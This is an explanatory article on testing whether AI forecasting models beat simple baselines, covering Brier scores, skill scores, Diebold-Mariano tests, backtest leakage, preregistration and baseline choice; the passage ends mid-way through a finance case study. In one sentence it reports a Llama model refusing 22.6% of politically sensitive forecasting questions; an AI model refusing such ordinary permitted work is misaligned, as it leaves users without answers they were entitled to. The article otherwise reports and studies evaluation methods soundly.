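# Testing whether an AI model's probability estimates beat a simple baseline: proper scoring rules and Diebold-Mariano tests

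## What it takes to show that one forecaster is better

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster gives for an event before anyone knows the outcome, such as 0.70 for rain tomorrow or 0.15 for a central bank cutting its interest rate in March. Weather services, economists, betting markets and large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) all produce such numbers. Most of the methods for judging them come from meteorology, where scoring forecasts is routine, and from economics, where there have long been rival forecasts of inflation or growth to compare.

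Companies that sell forecasting models usually support them with an average error. Lightning Rod Labs, which trains language models to forecast, announced that its Foresight V4 model scored 0.1633 on questions from Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events. Lower scores are better. The company reported that the model did 25.9% better than a naive guess at the base rate, the share of questions that turn out yes, which implies a score of about 0.220 for the naive guess. It gave neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. A buyer deciding whether to pay for such a model, or a regulator deciding whether a hospital or bank may rely on one, needs to know whether the model is better than the naive guess or its developer got lucky with the questions.

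### Scoring one question

The outcome of a yes/no question is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0. A forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who answers 0.50 to everything scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

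A score needs something to stand beside it, and that is the job of the baseline, a simple rival forecaster that a skilled one should beat. It may be a constant forecast at the base rate, or the current price in a prediction market. Subtracting the model's score from the baseline's on the same question gives the score difference, so a positive number favours the model. Suppose that the model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and the baseline gives it 0.30:

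| | Model (0.60) | Baseline (0.30) | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 | +0.33 |
| The event does not happen | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 | −0.27 |

If 0.60 is exactly right, meaning that events of this kind happen six times in ten, the model still loses to the baseline on four such questions in ten. Its average gain is 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 0.27, or 0.09 per question. But over five independent questions of this kind, it will finish behind the baseline nearly a third of the time, even though its probabilities are correct.

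The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, and older publications sometimes use his original scale. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which makes every score twice its modern value and the worst possible score 2. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 on his scale and 0.21 on the modern one. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. Scores from different publications can be compared only when they are on the same scale.

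### Why the lower average does not settle it

Economists can take a forecast of US inflation from a survey of professional forecasters or infer one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) supposes that over some period the survey has a mean squared error of 1.80 and the bonds 1.92. (Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the actual figure; the Brier score is the same quantity for outcomes that can only be 0 or 1.) Even if the two were equally accurate in the long run, their errors over any particular period would differ a little. So we can't tell from these two figures alone whether the survey is, in Diebold's words, "truly superior or merely lucky".

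The two average scores aren't enough to tell whether the survey's lead of 0.12 is due to luck. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if the survey had been slightly ahead in almost every quarter for twenty years, but the lead could easily be luck if it came entirely from one quarter and the survey had trailed in most of the others. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs the difference in scores for each period or question.

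In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995), Diebold and Roberto Mariano used those differences to build what is now known as the Diebold-Mariano test. They designed it to work with many measures of error besides the squared gap. The test appeals to buyers and regulators because it requires only the two sets of forecasts and the outcomes. As Diebold stresses, the forecasts may come from a survey, expert judgement or a proprietary model whose workings the analyst never sees.

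One forecaster can be better than another on the questions in a test, or across the larger population of similar questions. A developer's average describes performance on the test, but a buyer almost always cares about the population, because the model will be used on new questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic proposes treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population and using the statistics to estimate the average score in that population. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for AI tests in general. Two models can differ significantly on the test questions without differing significantly across the population, because the second comparison has to allow for luck in which questions were drawn.

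### Four statistical terms

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a test can reject. Here, it is the assumption that the model and the baseline have the same expected score, so the mean difference between their scores is zero over the whole population of questions.

The *standard error* measures how far a mean typically falls from its true value because of which questions happened to be sampled. When the questions are independent, it is the standard deviation of the per-question score differences divided by the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the number of questions halves it.

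A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis, and everything else assumed in the calculation, were true. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if the two forecasters were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. ForecastBench, for example, compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are elite human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI. The test was one-sided, meaning that it counted only gaps in one direction, and its null hypothesis was equal accuracy. If that hypothesis were true, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one,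 in that direction, about 41% of the time. The result therefore gives no reason to reject equal accuracy, but it doesn't establish it either, because a modest advantage for either side would fit the same data.

A *95% confidence interval* gives a range for the true mean difference. In the simplest case, it runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed mean to 1.96 above it. If it excludes zero, the corresponding two-sided test is significant at the 0.05 level. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not, so the 95% describes the method. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that intervals computed this way in valid applications contain the true value 95% of the time on average.

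In an invented example from Miller, two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", take a mathematics test of 5,000 questions and a programming test of 164. Galleon leads in mathematics by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7 and a confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.8. Dreadnought's lead in programming is larger, at 3.1 points, but it is weaker evidence of a real difference because the standard error is 2.1 and the interval, −1.0 to 7.2, includes zero.

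People often misread p-values and confidence intervals, and training only partly prevents this. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies covering more than 15,000 people, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found widespread errors in every group. One common error is to read a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability of that assumption. Another error is to assume that a statistically significant effect is large. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, points out that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

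Greenland and colleagues warn that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including the assumption that nobody picked the result for publication because it looked good. This is probably the most useful warning for judging a developer's claim, because a small p-value may mean either that the model beats the baseline or that the developer tried six sets of questions and reported the best.

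### Accurate, calibrated, or more skilful than a rival

Announcements of forecasting models tend to conflate three claims: that the model is accurate, that it is calibrated, and that it is more skilful than a named rival. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, distinguishes them in its guide to checking forecasts.

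The Brier score measures accuracy, the level of agreement between forecasts and outcomes. How good a given score is depends heavily on the questions. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always answers 0.02 scores about 0.02, which looks much better than Foresight V4's 0.1633 but takes no ability. The working group warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill.

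Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. One model can be better calibrated than another but less accurate. In the figures from Lightning Rod Labs, the older Foresight V3 has a smaller calibration error than V4 (0.0565 against 0.0645) but a worse Brier score (0.1711 against 0.1633). A forecaster who gives the base rate every time can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about any individual question.

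The working group defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. It is usually expressed as a skill score, the fraction by which the model reduces the baseline's score, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the baseline's. A skill score is therefore meaningful only if the baseline is named. In August 2025, Lightning Rod Labs published a test of an earlier model, Foresight-32B, on 251 live Polymarket questions. The model scored 0.199. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which gives the model a skill score of about 20% against that baseline. The market price scored 0.170 on the same questions, which gives the model a skill score of about −17% against the market. Both skill scores are correct, so a company could publish only the first without saying anything false.

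Only a claim of skill compares one forecaster with another, and this is the claim a Diebold-Mariano test addresses. A developer who says that a model gives "better" probabilities is claiming skill, even if the announcement doesn't say what the model is better than.

### An invented test

In a hypothetical test, a developer collects 400 yes/no questions, of which 120 turn out yes and 280 no, a base rate of 30%. The baseline forecast is 0.30 for every question. It scores 0.49 on each yes and 0.09 on each no, for an average of 0.210. The developer's model averages 0.190. The mean score difference is 0.020 in the model's favour, and the skill score is 1 − 0.190/0.210, or 9.5%.

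Over 400 questions, a mean difference of 0.020 gives the model a total lead of 8. The earlier question, where the model's probability was 0.60 and the baseline's was 0.30, adds 0.33 to that lead if the event happens and subtracts 0.27 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.60. If fourteen questions like that one had turned out no instead of yes, they would have erased the model's lead.

Real tests produce gaps of about this size, some of which could easily be due to chance. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models from 2024 and 2025 only the text of Polymarket questions, without search or background material. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after mid-2025, a constant forecast at the base rate scored 0.216. Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.210, but its 95% interval of 0.200 to 0.220 included the baseline's score. Anthropic's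 Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, and its interval of 0.173 to 0.193 was entirely below the baseline. A table of average scores would show both models ahead of the base rate. The invented test has only about a quarter as many questions, so if its scores were as scattered as these, its intervals would be nearly twice as wide.

Whether the lead of 0.020 is evidence of skill depends on how the developer chose the 400 questions, whether a constant forecast of 0.30 was a fair baseline, how widely the score differences on individual questions vary around their mean, and how many of the questions depended on the same election or the same day in the markets. The two average scores don't include this information.

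## Stating the claim and fixing the questions in advance

Suppose the developer in the invented test had announced beforehand only that "our model is better calibrated than simple methods". Almost any result would fit that claim. A model that scored worse than the constant forecast of 0.30 on the Brier score might still have a smaller calibration error than some other simple method, or score better on the questions about elections, or score better once the developer switched on web search. The developer could check all of these afterwards and report whichever came out well.

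A testable claim settles those choices while the outcomes are still unknown. For the invented test, it could look like this:

| What the claim must fix | In the invented test |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with web search on and a published prompt |
| Questions | All yes/no questions on politics and economics that open on one forecasting site in March and have deadlines by the end of June |
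| Forecast date | Noon on the day after a question opens, one forecast per question |
| Baseline | 0.30 for every question, the share of yes answers on the same site the year before |
| Score | Mean Brier score |
| Smallest difference that matters | 0.01 |

The claim is then that the model will have a lower mean Brier score than the baseline on these questions, and that a lead below 0.01 would be too small to matter. The claim no longer includes the word "calibrated", because better calibration does not always mean a better Brier score, as with Foresight V3 and V4. A developer who meant calibration would have to name a measure of it.

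The claim should specify the prompt because the prompt can change the score a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that, on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, "Tournament" models receive the market's current forecast and "Baseline" models do not. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's runs of its own models on identical questions with and without the market price. The median was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and answering 50% every time earns 50. A developer who published only the second figure would hide that most of the apparent skill came from the market price.

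"Forecasting questions" is too loose a description of the population, because the usual sources are lopsided. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that about half of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's question bank came from a single database of armed conflict, and 468 of the 914 from Polymarket were about sport. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ForecastBench* that the benchmark evens this out by drawing the same number of questions from each source. A developer who takes whatever a site offers will end up testing the model on the topics that interest the site's users.

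The model and the baseline also have to forecast at the same moment, since most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. Dominus scored market prices taken ten days apart on 3,175 questions. The earlier prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the later ones 0.0767. Waiting ten days alone improved the score by 0.0076, more than a third of the invented model's lead.

The 0.01 in the last row of the table, about 5% of the baseline's score, is a judgement about how large a lead must be to be useful. Few buyers would pay for a lead of 0.001, even a statistically significant one. Another buyer might reasonably choose a different figure, as long as they choose it before anyone sees the result.

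### Live tests and backtests

The safest questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In a live test such as ForecastBench, the model forecasts these events and the tester waits for the outcomes. In the original design that Karger and colleagues describe, teams received 1,000 questions 24 hours before their forecasts were due, too many for people to answer by hand in that time.

The drawback of live testing is that it is slow. New models wait 50 days before they join ForecastBench's leaderboard, and some of its questions have horizons of ten years. FutureSearch, a company that builds a forecasting agent, calls a live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI". It does most of its development on questions that have already resolved but treats live tournaments as its "test of record", which seems sensible.

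A test on resolved questions is called a backtest. The tester picks a past date, tries to restrict the model to what was known then, and asks it about later events whose outcomes are now known. This gives results within hours, but they are useful only if the restriction holds, and it often fails. When information about the outcome reaches the model, this is called leakage, and Paleka and colleagues describe three main ways it happens.

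The first problem is logical. In 2021, a forecasting site could have asked, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" A developer running a backtest in 2025 might include this question because the answer was already known to be no. But the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a 2025 backtest could never include the question with the answer yes. A model that can tell when the test is being run can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

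Some published datasets contain such questions. Halawi and colleagues collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had resolved early in this way. In a second dataset, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

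Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in a third dataset, by Dai and colleagues, asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to guess the answers from the wording of the questions alone. It was right more than 80% of the time on yes/no questions, where always giving the same answer would be right half the time. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%.

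Their remedy for logical leakage is to admit a question only if the tester could confirm every possible answer by the time of the test. Live tests need this rule too, because one that stopped in June and discarded every question still open would keep the Sudan question only if war had broken out. The deadline in the invented claim prevents this kind of selection.

The second route is web search. Search engines let a user limit results to pages from before a given date, but a page may have changed since then or may include a sidebar of current headlines. The ranking of results can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

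El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. They ran date-restricted searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and used a language model to grade the pages returned. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2016 article whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023.

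They then tested the effect on forecasts for 93 questions. The model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it. The difference probably overstates the effect in an ordinary backtest, because every question had at least one such revealing page, and the model saw these pages without harmless ones mixed in. Still, the gap of 0.134 is more than six times the lead in the invented test. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen, dated copy of the web instead.

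Switching search off leaves the third route, the model's own training. Developers publish a cut-off date after which a model supposedly has no knowledge, but they offer it as guidance, not a guarantee. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, with an official cut-off of October 2023, answered that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They accept that this may have been a guess, since the press had discussed such a visit in October. The model's release date is a firmer limit, although a company can still add newer facts to the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.

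### Why a significance test cannot remove leakage

Leakage usually biases the comparison in the model's favor, because a constant forecast of 0.30 scores 0.210 on the invented questions regardless of what anyone can find on the web.

A model with no skill could score slightly better than the developer's model if it had access to the answers to 40 of the 400 questions. In this example, 12 of those 40 answers are yes, the same share as in the whole test, and the model answers 0.30 to every other question, like the baseline. It scores 0 on the 40 leaked questions and averages 0.210 on the rest, which gives 0.189 overall, compared with 0.190 for the developer's model.

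This result would pass a significance test, because the lead of 0.021 is nearly five standard errors from zero. The test is for judging whether chance in the choice of questions could have produced the lead, and chance was not the cause here. Collecting another thousand questions in the same way would only make the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

Paleka and colleagues found that 10% of the questions in the dataset by Tao and colleagues, or 40 in every 400, give away their answers. They don't claim that this makes any published result wrong, since a model may not use the giveaway.

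Leakage can also distort comparisons between models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared the average forecast of ten large commercial models with that of five small ones. On 208 questions, many of which had resolved before the newer models' cut-offs, the large models scored 0.254 and the small ones 0.345, a gap of 35.8%. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cut-off, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, a gap of 8.9%. Nearly all of the change came from the large models doing worse, while the scores of the small models, most of which had older training data, hardly changed.

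### Can a developer measure the leak and subtract it?

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the tester suspects that it has memorised answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is uninformative. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of it to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so that no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still failed, with score gaps of up to 0.061 between the older and newer questions.

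A model legitimately knows more about the months close to its cut-off, and this knowledge goes stale. A decline in accuracy over time can therefore come from staleness, leakage or both. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't separate the two, however many questions there are. Some of the collapse in Douven's gap may also be due to staleness.

They also calculate how much a partial leak lowers the Brier score. Suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is then 1 − *w* times the honest error. Because the Brier score squares the error, it falls to (1 − *w*)² of its honest value, a fractional reduction of *w*(2 − *w*). If the honest forecast was 0.30 and the event happened, the honest score is 0.49. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.65, cuts the score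 to about 0.12, which is three quarters of the reduction a full leak would give.

To test their methods on models whose exposure to the outcomes was known, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The two sets of documents were the same, except that one stated the outcomes and the other had them removed. One document per question that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen improved it by about 0.04, and sixty-four by 0.063. If those figures carried over to the invented test, a single news story per question revealing the outcome would account for half of the model's lead.

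Correcting a backtest requires something from outside it, such as a second model that is free of leakage and whose knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate. The tester can then estimate the inflation and add it back to the measured score. Applied to commercial models, these methods detected one clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at the December 2025 cut-off of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious under the usual check, but they could reliably detect only inflation of roughly 0.05 to 0.10. They would probably have missed a leak large enough to create the entire 0.020 lead in the invented test. Zhang and Stadie prefer live forecasts when the tester has time to wait, and for leads this small there is little alternative.

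### Missing answers, repeated questions and disputed outcomes

Some decisions that seem minor can change the result by as much as the model's lead over the baseline. One is how to handle questions the model doesn't answer. In Douven's study, a Llama model at first refused 22.6% of the questions, all of them politically sensitive, and Google's Gemini Flash failed to give a usable number on 88%. Follow-up prompts recovered nearly all of these. If Douven had dropped those questions instead, each model would have been scored on a different set.

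ForecastBench originally replaced missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 0.5 on all others. Dominus reports that models now need to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that missing forecasts are set to 0.5. In the invented test, filling gaps with the baseline's 0.30 would make the score difference zero on those questions, which is fair if a user would fall back on the base rate when the model gave no forecast. Filling them with 0.5 would make the model's score worse than the baseline's by an average of 0.04 per gap. Either rule is acceptable if the developer chooses it beforehand.

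Repeated forecasts on one question are easy to miss. In ForecastBench, some questions require up to eight forecasts that differ only in resolution date, and the same question can return in a later round. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a set of 400 question-date pairs contains only 355 distinct questions. Treating all 400 as independent would make the standard error too small. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) partly addresses this by keeping one randomly chosen round per question, but it keeps all the resolution dates within that round. The invented claim allows one forecast per question, which is simpler but discards information.

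People sometimes disagree about what happened, or the site records the wrong answer. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that an automated method in their earlier work got 1–5% of outcomes wrong. Such mistakes hurt a confident forecaster most. If the model gives 0.95 to an event that happens, its score difference against the baseline is +0.49, but if the site wrongly records a no, the difference becomes −0.81. Four such mistakes, 1% of the questions, would cut the model's total lead of 8 by 5.2. The plan should therefore name the source that settles each question and the person who rules on disputes, who shouldn't see the forecasts. Ambiguous questions should be thrown out under the same rules and before anyone has seen the scores, because afterwards it is very tempting to let the scores influence which ones to drop.

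Recalibration needs a rule as well. Many developers adjust a model's raw probabilities with a curve, fitted to past outcomes, that makes them all more or less extreme. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus results and outside research, reports that one such method, Platt scaling, improved forecasting bots' scores on yes/no questions by 0.016, which is most of the invented model's lead. The gain is legitimate if the developer fits the curve to questions outside the test, preferably earlier ones. A curve fitted to the 400 test questions will partly reflect chance patterns in their outcomes, and the score will overstate the model's accuracy. When combining several models' forecasts, Douven fitted the weights on 160 earlier questions and scored the result on the 94 later ones.

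### Registering the plan

A developer who settles all of this privately can still change it when the results disappoint. Preregistration is meant to prevent that. *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) defines it as publishing a detailed plan for the data, the analysis and the researchers' predictions before collecting any data.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts pre-registration to machine learning. Developers complete one form before training and another before testing. The first covers the outcome, data, measure of success and baselines. The second records the finished model, any changes to the first form and whether the developer has already looked at the test data.

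Their reason is that small choices can greatly change a result. In earlier work on how widely social media posts spread, Hofman's team could report accuracy close to 100% by predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts. Very few posts get that many, so predicting "no" is nearly always right. When they predicted the number of re-posts from the same data, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both would be tempted to publish only the first result.

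Hofman and colleagues also watched six doctoral students use the forms and asked what they would do if the test score were lower than expected. Three of them, none of whom was trying to cheat, described steps that involved going back to the test data, which could have biased the result if not reported in full. Six students are too few to show how common this is.

Researchers can still change a registered plan, but registration lets readers see the change. Zhang and Stadie specified in advance how they would look for a jump at GPT-5.5's cut-off, and that analysis gave an estimate of 0.078. A second version, restricted to questions with similar time horizons, gave 0.108, and they labelled it as a departure from the plan. A cautious reader can use the smaller estimate.

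A registered plan is much stronger evidence for a live test than for a backtest. In a backtest the outcomes already exist, so a developer could run the model in private, find a set of questions on which it wins, and only then register the plan. A question on the registration form about earlier access to the data helps only if the developer answers honestly. In a live test, the dates on the plan and the forecasts show that both were made before the outcomes were known. The plan still has to be public from the start, because the usual registries let authors keep a plan private until they choose to release it, and a developer could register six plans and release only the one that worked.

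## Choosing the baseline to beat

The invented model scores 0.190, and the developer compared it with a baseline that forecasts 0.30 for every question and scores 0.210. The same 400 forecasts could look much better or much worse against other baselines. The table lists the usual ones, roughly from easiest to hardest to beat.

| Baseline | Information it may use | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
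| Always 50% | None | The model knows something, if only that most answers are no |
| Overall base rate | Outcomes of earlier questions | It can tell likely events from unlikely ones |
| Base rate for each type of question | Types and outcomes of earlier questions | It can do so among questions of the same type |
| Persistence (no change) | The current state, and how often it changed in the past | It can anticipate change |
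| Small statistical model | The same data as the language model | It gets more out of the data than simple arithmetic does |
| Older or cheaper language model | The same prompt and search results | The newer or dearer model is an improvement |
| Market price or crowd median | Whatever traders or forecasters know at that moment | It has information or judgement that the crowd lacked |

A baseline may use only information available when the model makes its forecast. The ranking of baselines from weakest to strongest is only approximate, since an old language model may do worse than the base rate.

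The most useful baseline is usually whatever the buyer would use without the model. Someone who can look up a market price gains little from a model that beats only the base rate. If no market exists, last year's results may be the best alternative.

### Constant forecasts

Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, which is easy to beat when most answers are no. In the invented test, always answering 30% beats it by 0.04, a skill score of 16%. "Better than random" can be an even weaker claim, because a program that picks its probabilities at random between 0 and 1 has an expected score of about 0.333, the figure *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses for a random predictor.

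Language models can nevertheless do worse than a constant forecast of 50% when the outcomes are evenly balanced. All 15 models in Douven's study did so on the full set of 208 questions, of which 107 turned out yes. Their scores ranged from 0.273 to 0.413. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four newer models on 144 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The models scored between 0.258 and 0.300 without search results and between 0.217 and 0.244 with them. Overconfidence can make a model do worse than 50%. Even with search results, events to which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave a probability near 0.05 happened 38% of the time.

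A constant forecast at the correct base rate *b* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.21 when *b* is 0.30. The tester still has to choose which questions to calculate *b* from. The invented plan uses the previous year's questions. Li and colleagues used the outcomes of the test questions themselves, which no forecaster could have known.

If a share *b* of the test questions turn out yes, a constant forecast *c* scores *b*(1 − *b*) + (*c* − *b*)². The best constant is therefore *b* itself, which can only be calculated after the test, and a constant fixed beforehand can at most equal it. In the invented test, the previous year's share and the test share are both 0.30. If the previous year's share had been 0.40, the baseline would have scored 0.220, and the model's lead would have grown from 0.020 to 0.030 with no change in its forecasts.

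The hindsight version therefore makes the test slightly harder for the model, which counts in favour of the four Claude models that beat it by 0.024 to 0.033 in the study by Li and colleagues. A rate fixed beforehand is a forecast that someone could have made, but a developer can make a model look better by picking an outdated one. Both are easy to report, and a large gap between them is a warning that the questions have changed.

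### A base rate for each type of question

Some kinds of event are more common than others, and a forecaster can exploit this without understanding any individual question. Suppose that the 400 invented questions fall into four types, with the same shares of yes answers as the year before:

| Type of question | Questions | Yes | Score of the type's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an economic figure exceed expectations? | 100 | 50 | 0.25 |
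| Will this candidate win the election? | 100 | 30 | 0.21 |
| Will the bill pass by the deadline? | 100 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Will the minister leave office by the deadline? | 100 | 20 | 0.16 |
| All questions | 400 | 120 | 0.195 |

Against this baseline, the model's advantage shrinks from 0.020 to 0.005 and its skill score from 9.5% to 2.6%. The remaining advantage is half the 0.01 that the developer had named as the smallest difference that matters. This doesn't refute the registered claim, which was about the constant 0.30. But a buyer could get three quarters of the benefit from last year's results and a spreadsheet, without buying the model.

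Setting the baseline from the test questions' own outcomes distorts the comparison more when each question type has its own rate than when all questions share one. Suppose a tester divides the 400 questions into twenty types of twenty, and every type has the same true rate of 30%. By chance, some types will have 15% yes answers and others 45%. A baseline that used those shares would score about 0.1995 on average, reducing the model's lead by half even though the differences between types contain no real information. Rates by type should therefore come from earlier questions.

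*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses a stronger rule that also needs no language model. The rule uses the market price where there is one, and otherwise the base rate for the question's source and subtype. It scored 69.9 on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better. The paper compared it with four AI agents that had web search: the paper's own and three from the top of the benchmark's leaderboard. Only the paper's own agent, which scored 73.3, beat the rule significantly overall. Two of the others had forecast only half the questions, which made an advantage harder to detect.

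### Persistence, small models and older models

A persistence forecast assumes that things stay as they are. For a yes/no question, the tester has to turn this assumption into a probability. If unemployment is 4.2% and the question is whether it will exceed 4.5% in three months, the tester can count how often unemployment rose by more than 0.3 points over past three-month periods. If it did in 8% of them, the forecast is 0.08.

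Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, averaged persistence with standard time-series methods on 520 questions about subjects such as economic statistics, armed conflict and share prices. After recalibration, this baseline scored 0.174, and adding the forecasts of four language models improved the score to 0.169. On the 95 questions about financial prices, the improvement was only 0.0003, from about 0.242, so neither method did much better than a coin toss.

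Leakage can affect baselines too. Statistical agencies revise economic figures after publishing them, so a persistence forecast built on the revised figures would use information that nobody had on the forecast date. Tiwari and colleagues avoided this by using the data as they stood on that date.

Comparing a model with its predecessor shows whether an upgrade is worth paying for, not whether the model beats a simple baseline. In the study by Li and colleagues, the larger of two Qwen models beat the smaller by 0.024, a significant difference. But the smaller model was 0.018 worse than the base rate, so the larger one was only roughly level with the base rate. A developer could therefore truthfully announce a big improvement in a model that doesn't beat a constant forecast. A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor, as when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the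 same questions, also a significant difference.

Both models need the same search results, or the comparison may partly measure the search service. When Tao and colleagues gave one model results from four search services, its score varied by up to 0.043 depending on the service. The scores of the four models they compared on identical results differed by only 0.027.

### Two finance studies in which a simple rival changed the verdict

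In *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting*, Guan and Chen (2026) tested whether a language model could rank seven investment styles, such as buying small companies or cheap shares, by their returns. At the end of each month from April 2023 to March 2026, their system found the four past months that most resembled the current one in growth, inflation, interest rates and market volatility. A small Qwen model summarised those months as a rule, then used its recent rules and the latest economic news to score the seven styles.

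The measure of success was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The system's median correlation over the 36 months was 0.154. On its own, this looks like evidence that the language model had learned something about markets.

The simple baseline found similar months in the same way, but replaced the language model with an average of the returns that had followed those months. This nearest-neighbour method had a median of 0.161, so most of the success in a typical month seems to come from the data and the search for similar months. The language model had a higher mean, 0.131 against 0.070, which suggests that it did better in some months with extreme results. But results vary so much from month to month that the standard error of a 36-month mean is about 0.075, which is larger than the gap between the two means.

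Even that advantage depends on how many similar months the baseline averages. When Guan and Chen used eight instead of four, the baseline's mean rose to 0.133 and its median to 0.179, both above the language model's. They rightly kept four as the main comparison, because they had fixed it in advance and eight was the best of the five settings they tried. They didn't rerun the language model with eight, and only the language model read summaries of economic news, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Still, a developer who chose a nearest-neighbour baseline's settings carelessly could easily report a lead that a better setting would remove.

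*Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (Mohanty, 2026) tested whether a language model's reading of the news could improve forecasts of risk in the US stock market. Each day, an OpenAI model read up to 25 headlines and rated their overall importance from 0 to 100. The forecasts were for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. For each fund, the targets were the size of the next day's price movement and whether it would be unusually large.

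The ratings had a correlation of 0.14 with the size of SPY's next-day movement. But option prices already reflect how much movement traders expect, and once Mohanty accounted for them, the correlation fell to about 0.06. The planned test was therefore whether adding the ratings improved a baseline built from option prices.

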